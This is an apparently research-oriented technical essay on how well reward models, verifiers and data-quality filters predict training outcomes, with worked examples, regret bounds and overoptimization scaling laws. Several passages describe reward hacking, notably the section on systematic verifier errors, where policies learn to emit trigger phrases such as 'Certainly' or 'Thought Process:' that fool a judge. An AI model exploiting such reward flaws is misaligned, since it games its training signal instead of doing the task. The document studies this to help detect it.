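Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting policy writes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, so its average true reward is 0.255. Either proxy in the table could be used to train this policy. The flat proxy ranks the outputs correctly but barely separates B from C. The steep proxy wrongly ranks B above A.

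| | Flat proxy | Steep proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for A, B, C | 1, 0.01, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.0149 | 0.495 |
| Reward variance at the start | 0.010 | 0.247 |
| First slope for A | +0.00985 | +0.00005 |
| First slope for B | −0.00240 | +0.24745 |
| First slope for C | −0.00745 | −0.24750 |
| Initial rise in true reward, per unit of time | 0.0007 | 0.061 |

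The slopes come from the formula. For example, the slope for A under the flat proxy is 0.01 × (1 − 0.0149) = 0.00985, and the slope for B under the steep proxy is 0.49 × (1 − 0.495) = 0.24745. The last row is the sum of three products, each of which is a slope times the matching slope of the true reward (0.00745 for A, 0.12005 for B and −0.1275 for C). One unit of time is roughly one step with a learning rate of 1.

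Which proxy is better depends on when training stops. At first, the true reward rises about 83 times as fast under the steep proxy, which is the less accurate one. In a numerical solution with no KL penalty, the true reward reaches about 0.47 by time 10 under the steep proxy and only 0.26 under the flat one. But the steep proxy is leading the policy to write B every time, so the true reward levels off at 0.5. Under the flat proxy, A slowly becomes more common, and the more common it is, the faster it grows. The true reward under the flat proxy overtakes that under the steep one around time 70 and approaches the maximum of 1.

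A reward model's value also depends on the starting policy. If we swap the starting probabilities of A and B and leave both reward models unchanged, the policy writes A 49% of the time and B 1%. The variance of the flat proxy is then 0.250 and that of the steep proxy 0.067, and the true reward initially rises twice as fast under the flat proxy.

Scaling up the flat proxy's rewards only partly fixes its problem. Dividing each proxy's rewards by their standard deviation narrows the initial gap from 83 times to about 17. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* adds that scaling up the rewards also scales up the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and its preliminary experiments with scaling left the trends unchanged. GRPO's normalization complicates the comparison more, because it divides by the standard deviation within each group of answers. In a group with only Bs and Cs, that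 division makes a lead of 0.01 count as much as a lead of 1. The theorems don't cover this step, which would remove most of the flat proxy's disadvantage here. With a real reward model, though, a lead that small may be mostly error, which the division would also magnify.

### Experiments with language models

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* first tested the theory on real networks with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and relabelled all the preference data. Five reward models were trained on this data. They differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, with the rest coming from a standard dataset of other models' answers. A sixth was the true reward multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance.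 All the rewards were put on a common scale, and the policy was then trained on each with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer with the average of the others.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
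| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. This confirms the mechanism, but the comparison is artificial, because shrinking the rewards on half of the prompts a thousandfold removes almost all of those prompts' effect on training. It doesn't show that anyone has built an accurate reward model with this fault. The unmodified true reward is better evidence. It had less variance than any of the five trained reward models, and for the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did.

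That lead didn't last, because with longer training on a proxy the policy started to exploit the proxy's errors, and the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate rewards also reached a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting policy. This matches the worked example, where the steep proxy leads early but has the lower ceiling.

Variance predicts the gain in true reward less reliably than these results might suggest. After one epoch, its correlation with that gain across the six reward models was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. But the negative figure is largely due to the artificial reward model, and with six data points a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to pass the usual test of significance. In four variations on the experiment, with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data, a different true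 reward and a different normalization, the correlation between variance and the true gain was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance predicted the rise in the proxy reward much better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98 across all five versions. This makes sense, since variance determines how fast the policy moves and accuracy helps determine whether it moves in a useful direction. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true gain well in four of the five versions, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.94, but poorly in the other, at 0.29.

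A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The best reward model differed across policies, as the theorem on starting policies allows. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not in the true reward. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best either. So the reversal occurs with real networks and sampled gradients, although these policies had only about 1 to 3 billion parameters and another reward model stood in for the true reward.

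### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance is a single number for a whole reward model. Shang and colleagues instead study individual errors, meaning outputs whose proxy reward differs from their true reward, and how each error affects the true reward during training. The effect depends on the output's true quality, its starting probability, and whether its proxy reward is above or below the policy's average.

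An error is usually benign if the wrong reward is still below the average at the start of training. Such an output loses probability anyway, so it matters little whether its reward is slightly or far too low, unless it is the best output. Errors on very improbable outputs are also benign, because an output's influence on the gradient is proportional to its probability. But this is guaranteed only if the output's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so long training may still amplify a rare error.

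The familiar harmful error is giving a bad output a high reward, which leads to reward hacking. According to the theory, a less obvious one is giving a middling reward to a bad output that is likely at the start of training. If that reward is above the average but below the best output's, training first moves probability towards the bad output. The policy can then get stuck there for a long time, even though the proxy still ranks the best output first.

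Some errors in a reward model speed up training. Suppose a mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one. Training on the true reward then makes the mediocre output dominate. Once the policy writes almost nothing else, its outputs all have nearly the same reward, so the slope is close to zero and training slows. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a very low reward prevents this. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough.

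The flat proxy in the worked example contains such an error, because it scores B at 0.01 instead of 0.5. Training on the true reward starts faster, with an initial rise of 0.031 per unit of time compared with 0.0007 for the flat proxy. But as B becomes more likely, the probability of A falls from 1% to about 0.3%. The policy needs roughly 800 units of time to reach an average true reward of 0.75, compared with roughly 75 under the flat proxy. Starting variance wrongly predicts that the true reward will get there sooner, since it is 0.067 for the true reward and 0.010 for the flat proxy. The true reward's variance collapses later, when almost every output is B.

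The proofs behind this classification cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a softmax policy that represents each output by a fixed list of features. The result on beneficial errors also assumes at first that the outputs have nothing in common. Without that assumption, the conclusion depends on how similar the best and the mediocre outputs are. If making one more likely makes the other less likely, the trap gets worse, and the policy may never reach the best output. If the two are similar, moving towards the mediocre output can lead the policy to the best one, and rewarding the mediocre output may even be necessary. Whether an error is beneficial can therefore depend on how the policy represents its outputs, and a list of the reward model's mistakes doesn't include that information.

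### Harm-aware accuracy

A reward-model test should not count errors that do no damage. Harm-aware accuracy therefore extends ordinary ranking accuracy by also counting a test example as correct when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt. The experimenters estimate this average from ten sampled outputs. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected answer scores 3 and the policy's average is 4. This example counts as a mistake under ordinary accuracy but as correct under harm-aware accuracy, because training would push the policy away from both answers. The average depends on the policy, so the same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracy for different policies.

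Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four language models with each of 13 public reward models, three times per combination. They again used ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. The measure usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

The published gains also show how much a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest score. The table gives each loss as a share of the best available gain. The first two measures use prompts from the policy's training data, and the last uses prompts from RewardBench 2.

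| Starting policy | Choice by harm-aware accuracy | Choice by ordinary accuracy | Choice by ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | 26% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0% | 18% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 22% | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy is the best of the 13 for both Llama policies. For OLMo it does worse than the model with the highest ordinary accuracy, and for Qwen both measures select the same model. The top two harm-aware scores for OLMo were only 0.880 and 0.878, and four policies are too few to tell how much the measure would help in general. Measuring accuracy on prompts from the training data helps more consistently. For OLMo, the reward model that was most accurate on the RewardBench 2 prompts produced the smallest gain of all 13.

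The ranking of one reward model in this experiment, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, varied widely between policies. Its ordinary accuracy on the training prompts is 82.8% whichever policy it trains, because the test pairs are the same. It produced the best result of the 13 for OLMo, with a gain of 0.281, and the worst for the larger Llama model, at 0.220. When it trained the smaller Llama model, the true reward fell by 1.945, and a GPT model used as an independent judge preferred the trained policy to the untrained one in only 0.9% of comparisons. Qwen also ended up well below its starting point. The lineage effect in RewardBench 2 is another case of a reward model's value depending on the policy.

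Harm-aware accuracy does not reveal this problem. InternLM2 scores 85.0% for the smaller Llama model, the same as one of the 13 reward models that trained it well, and 85.4% for OLMo. A small trial run with the intended policy would probably have exposed the problem much more reliably. Shang and colleagues suggest that the correlations are weak because rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward and because test sets often miss the prompts and outputs that matter in training.

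### Should a half-right answer earn half the reward?

The theory of mediocre outputs also applies to the decision of whether a verifier should give partial credit. Shang and colleagues added two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 prompts. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

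When the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. Answers that satisfied just that constraint were the mediocre output. With all-or-nothing rewards in the same setting, the policy learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Few answers were fully correct at the start, so success depended on sampling enough of them early in training. When the policy initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often, both schemes tended to work.

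The experimenters saw similar behaviour in two other language models, but they selected constraint pairs to illustrate each pattern, so we can't tell from the results how common the trap is. They also found uneven pairs for which models learned both constraints quickly with partial credit, while all-or-nothing rewards failed. A developer therefore can't tell from the grading rule alone whether partial credit will help. Knowing how often the starting policy produces half-right and fully right answers helps, but it isn't always enough.

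### Prompts that give no signal

Reward variance can also disappear because of the policy, even when the reward is perfect. Suppose an answer key gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and falls to zero when the policy always or never answers correctly. At $p = 0.95$, a group of eight answers is entirely correct about 66% of the time. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from such a group.

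*Calibrated Decision Rewards* measures how often this happens. Its reward comes from a 26-billion-parameter judge, which reads a problem and an answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct, without seeing the answer key or writing any reasoning. The experimenters average the probability over both orders of the options, which removes any preference for the first option, and then adjust it with a two-parameter correction fitted to 1,024 labelled answers. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct.

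They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and compared it with an ordinary judge, whose scores came from the same underlying model's next-token probabilities. The calibrated judge was the better reward by several measures. Its calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, against 0.141 for the ordinary judge. In groups of eight answers with exactly one correct, it ranked the correct answer first 59.3% of the time, against 52.3% for the ordinary judge.

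The effect on the trained policy was much less clear. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge, 75.5% with the ordinary one and 76.9% with the answer key itself. The 95% interval for the difference between the two judges runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points, and each reward had only one training run. One reason for the small difference is that in 57% of the training groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, which left almost no usable signal for either judge. The calibrated judge's better ranking could affect only the remaining 43%. A real improvement in a reward model can therefore have little effect on the final result when the policy's answers to a prompt are often all right or all wrong.

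Harder problems remove the all-correct groups but add all-wrong ones. For these, the experimenters tried graded partial credit. The judge estimates where the first error occurs, and a wrong answer gets half the fraction of steps before that point. If the judge is sure that the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 7, the answer gets 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.3. They trained on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, where between 42% and 51% of groups had no correct answer. Adding this credit to the answer key produced 75.7% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the answer key alone, which is well within the noise. The policy also showed no sign of getting trapped as the policy with two constraints did. This may be because a solution that goes wrong late is similar enough to a complete one that progress on one helps with the other, but the experiment didn't test this.

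The judge's reward worked less well on these problems without the answer key, and the policy reached 74.1%. The gap to the answer key could still be chance, but the reward had clearly deteriorated. The judge had become overconfident: it gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were right. Including the credit for steps, correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. This margin of 0.32, compared with 1 for the answer key, means the variance between right and wrong answers was only about a tenth as large. FuturixAI, which built the judge and ran the study, had fitted the correction to answers of mixed difficulty, and it did not carry over to problems where most answers were wrong.

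## When a small error in the reward guarantees a small loss

A developer could skip the trial run if a reward's measured error put a limit on the final policy's loss. This loss, usually called regret, is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the final policy. Short proofs give such a limit in three situations: when the error is small on every output, when it is small on average and the optimization is light, and when a verifier makes its mistakes at random.

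### A small error on every output

Let $r^*$ be the reference reward and $\hat r$ the proxy, and suppose they differ by at most $e$ on every output. A policy's average rewards, $J^*$ and $\hat J$, then also differ by at most $e$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the reference and $\hat\pi$ the best for the proxy,

$$J^*(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat J(\pi^*) + e \;\le\; \hat J(\hat\pi) + e \;\le\; J^*(\hat\pi) + 2e.$$

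The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy reward than $\hat\pi$. The regret is therefore at most $2e$, or 0.1 for an error of 0.05. The factor of 2 arises because the proxy reward may be up to $e$ too high for $\hat\pi$ and up to $e$ too low for the best policy. The proof also works if both policies must stay within the same KL budget. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general version for tasks with many steps. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, an error of 0.05 per step can add up to 5, and the limit on regret rises from 0.1 to 10.

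The guarantee requires the error to be at most $e$ on every output, which sampling can't establish. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 sampled answers and finds no error above $e$. The developer can then be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the policy's answers have larger errors. But those errors could be any size, and after optimization the policy may produce almost only answers that have them.

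When optimization is unlimited, no average error above zero is small enough to rule out a very large regret. For example, the starting policy might write one worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the proxy might give that answer the top reward of 1 while scoring every other answer correctly and below 1. The proxy's average error is then one in a million, but the policy with the highest proxy reward writes the worthless answer every time. If the answer were rarer, the average error would be smaller and the regret just as large.

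### A small average error and best-of-N

Limiting the optimization makes average error useful again. Best-of-N can raise an answer's probability $\pi(y)$ at most $N$-fold, because the answer has to be among the $N$ samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two answers have the same reward:

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N,$$

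where $F(y)$ is the chance that a sampled answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. A rare answer with the top score gets nearly the full $N$-fold increase, whereas one that starts at 50% can at most double.

Let $d$ be the average size of the error on the starting policy's outputs. After selection, the average is

$$\sum_y \pi_N(y)\,|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)| \;\le\; N \sum_y \pi(y)\,|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)| = Nd.$$

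With $N = 16$ and $d = 0.02$, the limit is 0.32, so if the selected answers have an average proxy reward of 0.90, their true average is at least 0.58. The regret relative to choosing from the same samples with the reference reward is also at most 0.32. This is because, when the proxy picks the wrong answer, the loss can't exceed its error on that answer plus its error on the best one, and the errors on all 16 samples add up to $16d$ on average.

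How close the real error comes to this limit depends on how the errors are spread. Both invented reward models below have an average error of 0.02 before selection.

| Source of the error | Average error after best-of-16 | Average error after best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer scores 0.02 too high | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2% of answers are worthless but get the top score | 0.28 | 0.87 |

Squared error separates these two cases better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$, for which the limit after selection is $\sqrt{N}\varepsilon$. For the evenly spread errors, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the limit is 0.08. For the concentrated ones, $\varepsilon$ is 0.14 and the limit is 0.57. This limit is correctly higher for the second reward model, which is riskier, although the limit of 0.32 is tighter in that case.

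Huang and colleagues show that the regret of best-of-N is at most about $C/N + \sqrt{N}\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. $C$ is large when the starting policy rarely produces good answers. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is good, but also more likely that best-of-N selects an answer the reward model scores too highly. Huang and colleagues also prove that regret can grow like $\sqrt{N}\varepsilon$ when the reward model errs on improbable answers. With the OASST reward model and a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell.

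Their alternative to best-of-N has a separate setting that limits how much any answer's probability can grow, however many samples the system draws. Its accuracy hardly fell as $N$ increased. Both methods had the same reward model, so the improvement came entirely from how the system used it.

Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely, but policy-gradient training has no such limit. This probably helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts the results of policy-gradient training less well than those of best-of-N. A KL penalty limits the policy's average drift, which is much weaker protection. For example, best-of-1,000 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most one in a thousand. Its KL divergence is at most 5.9 nats, by the usual formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Another policy with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats could give that answer 48% of the time.

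Training may never find an answer this rare, but Shang and colleagues' guarantee for such errors weakens quickly as training continues. Each extra unit of training time divides the maximum probability that counts as safely rare by about 22,000, even when the output features have length 1.

### Random and systematic verifier errors

A verifier can be wrong often without changing which policy is best, as long as its errors are random. This means that all right answers have the same chance of acceptance, and so do all wrong ones. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $c(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

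$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid y] = f + (t-f)\,c(y).$$

The average reward over a policy's answers is $f$ plus $(t-f)$ times the policy's accuracy. Because $f$ is constant, the expected gradient is the correct one multiplied by $t-f$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, a policy with 40% accuracy has an average reward of 0.48 and one with 60% accuracy has 0.62. The gap between the policies shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, but their order stays the same. If $t$ equals $f$, there is no training signal, and if $t$ is less than $f$, training favours wrong answers.

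A verifier can have high accuracy even when $t-f$, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, is small. If 10% of answers are right, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its $t-f$ is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports both error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $t-f$ is 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $t-f$ is 0.50.

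A weaker signal can still lower the final result. Halving the signal shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty as much as doubling the penalty would, so the policy stays closer to where it started. A weaker signal also takes more samples to distinguish from noise. GRPO's normalization also affects the result.

Experiments support the theory only roughly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes $t-f$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts slower learning. In a coding experiment, false positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same $t-f$.

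Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. The gain from random rewards mostly disappeared on a newer test. Researchers disagree about whether the training algorithm amplified habits the model already had, the model had seen the test questions, or something else explains the gain. A benchmark gain after training therefore isn't enough to show that the reward was informative.

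The guarantee fails when errors depend on something the policy can change. Suppose a verifier accepts all right answers and any wrong answer that begins with a certain phrase. If the starting policy begins 1% of its wrong answers with the phrase, $t-f$ is 0.99. But a policy that always begins with the phrase earns the full reward however bad its answers are. The error rates measured on the starting policy no longer apply once training changes how often the policy uses the phrase.

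Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment of this kind with arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a clean verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the policy never learned to exploit it. The harm depended on how much extra reward the trigger gave and how often the policy already used it.

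Similar failures happen with ordinary judges. In one training run, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The other five did not, so even a full training run can, by chance, fail to reveal an exploitable error.

Some systematic errors are much less dangerous. Incomplete unit tests raised one policy's training reward by about 8 points without affecting its accuracy on held-out problems, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. A verifier test should therefore measure error rates and also look for triggers that the policy can produce. It is less clear how much weight to put on any particular threshold, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

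### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

Subtracting one reward from another can make equivalent rewards look very different. For example, an agent might start five steps from a goal and get 10 points for reaching it. A second reward function also adds a point for every step towards the goal and takes one away for every step back. The two functions differ by a point on each of these steps, but every route to the goal earns exactly 5 extra points under the second, so both rank the routes in the same order.

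This is an example of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The function $\Phi$ gives each state a number (here, minus the distance to the goal), and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other added term changes the optimal policies for some reward in some environment. For a reward on complete answers, shaping amounts to adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt.

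Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, built on this result to compare rewards directly. Their distance, EPIC, first removes any shaping from the two rewards. It then computes their correlation $\rho$ over a chosen distribution of transitions (moves from one state to another) and converts $\rho$ to $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant shift or positive rescaling therefore have a distance of 0.

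EPIC's designers wanted to measure the distance between reward functions directly, partly because end-to-end tests can miss a bad reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A and passes the test. If A is unavailable after release, the agent goes to C, the worst option. An end-to-end test covers only the test environment, whereas EPIC can also compare the rewards for B and C.

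EPIC also comes with a limit on regret:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the reference rewards. The number $K$ has to be large enough that neither reward's optimal policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is in the chosen distribution. It has the same role as $N$ in the best-of-N bound. With 32 states, 4 actions and a uniform distribution, $K$ can be as high as 4,096, which makes the guarantee very weak.

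*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that with a broad distribution, EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. These distances also ignore how a reward is divided among an action's possible results, as long as the expected reward is unchanged. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, it gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC has no such guarantee, because individual rewards can be huge even when every policy earns nearly the same total. In the version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains,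 a distance near 0.5 means the two rewards are roughly unrelated, and one near 1 means they rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

In 49,152 comparisons in small random environments, a standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The distances were harder to estimate in a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. The estimates still put the different rewards in the expected order.

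The guarantee is much less useful for language models, because its constants can grow with the number of possible outputs. If there are $n$ outputs with varied rewards, one badly wrong reward changes an unweighted distance by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That one error can still cause the maximum regret, so the constant must be at least about $\sqrt{n}$, which is enormous for answers of even a few dozen tokens. Both distances also need a reference reward, which developers rarely have outside experiments.

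### The overoptimization curve

Developers can't use worst-case limits to predict the actual loss. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the loss for the models of the time. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs, then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

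Let $u$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(u) = u(\alpha - \beta u), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(u) = u(\alpha - \beta \log u).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $u = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $u$ is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak gain and the $u$ at which it occurs. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

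They explain the curve with two forms of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. In the regressional form, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer with a proxy score 2 points above average has an expected true reward 1 point above average. Half of the gain in proxy score is noise on average, but stronger selection never lowers the expected true reward. Similarly, a verifier with random errors gives a weaker signal that still favors correct answers.

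The fall after the peak therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form, in which optimization moves the policy to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better within that data but no better beyond a certain length. The paper connects regressional effects with $\alpha$ and extremal effects with $\beta$.

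A stage-wise score that predicted $\beta$ would show how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. Wen and colleagues later worked out how accuracy should relate to overoptimization if the noise were purely regressional, but their reward models did not follow the prediction. Held-out loss and accuracy are different measures, so the findings don't strictly conflict, but together they give little reason to infer robustness from a single score.

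*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the original RL formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, so these methods can still overoptimize. Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual KL formula for best-of-N, which Gao and colleagues used for their horizontal axis, gives only an upper bound on the true divergence. The formula is accurate when every answer is improbable, but with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats while the formula keeps growing with N.

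The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is now the KL budget. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of that many draws rises only with the square root of $\log M$. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The KL budget should also grow only in proportion to $\log M$, because a larger one adds risk without raising the ceiling.

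They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80%. The evidence that peak gain grows slowly with $M$ is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$ for the larger proxies.

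These results come from selecting or reweighting 8,192 stored answers per prompt, without training a policy. No answer in the pool can become more than 8,192 times as likely as it was, so the experiments can't show whether the same budget is safe when training can make a rare answer common.

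## Data filters: judging documents and judging what a model learns from them

A data filter selects documents much as best-of-N sampling selects answers, by scoring them all and keeping the highest. If it keeps 10% of the documents, each one's share of the training data becomes ten times as large, so an average scoring error of $d$ across all documents becomes at most $10d$ across those kept. But the kept documents are used together to train a model, and limiting the scoring error doesn't limit how much quality that model loses, because its quality also depends on how much text the filter leaves, how often training repeats that text, and how the documents interact.

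### What a quality classifier selects

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes the classifier in a typical quality filter as a logistic regression. Its input is 384 numbers that an embedding model computes from each document, and it trains on equal numbers of documents from a small high-quality set and from ordinary web text. The quality score it outputs is the estimated probability that a document came from the high-quality set.

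If the classifier is as accurate as possible, the score of a document $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the document's probabilities in the high-quality set and in the web text. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose that news articles make up 10% of both collections, while worked science problems make up 2% of the high-quality set and 0.1% of the web text. The news articles score 0.5 and the science problems 0.95, although news articles are five times as common in the high-quality set. A document gets a high score only if it is much rarer on the web than among the good examples.

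A developer can evaluate such a filter by measuring its accuracy on held-out labeled documents, by examining the text it keeps, or by training a model on that text and measuring the model's performance. To examine the text, people can read samples, or software can measure how closely it resembles the high-quality set. Only the trained model's performance is an end-to-end measure.

These measures can conflict, because stricter filtering can improve a model's answers while moving its training data away from the high-quality examples it is supposed to resemble. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports on 350-million-parameter models trained on text that was filtered with increasing strictness to resemble one of five high-quality sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for every high-quality set except ARC-Easy itself, the model's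 loss on that set first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the high-quality text worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

To explain this, the experimenters divided one high-quality set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the model's predictions on the top tenth and sharply worsened them on the bottom tenth, which resembled ordinary web text. In effect, the filter also discards the part of the high-quality set that is less useful for the benchmarks.

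If this explanation is right, a filter can produce better training data than the examples it learned from. To test this, the experimenters selected 20% of the web text with one classifier and treated it as a plentiful high-quality set. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%. They then built a second classifier to recognize the set. A model trained on the 1% of text that the second classifier scored highest reached 53.8%. A developer who judged the second filter by how faithfully it reproduced the high-quality set would have missed this gain.

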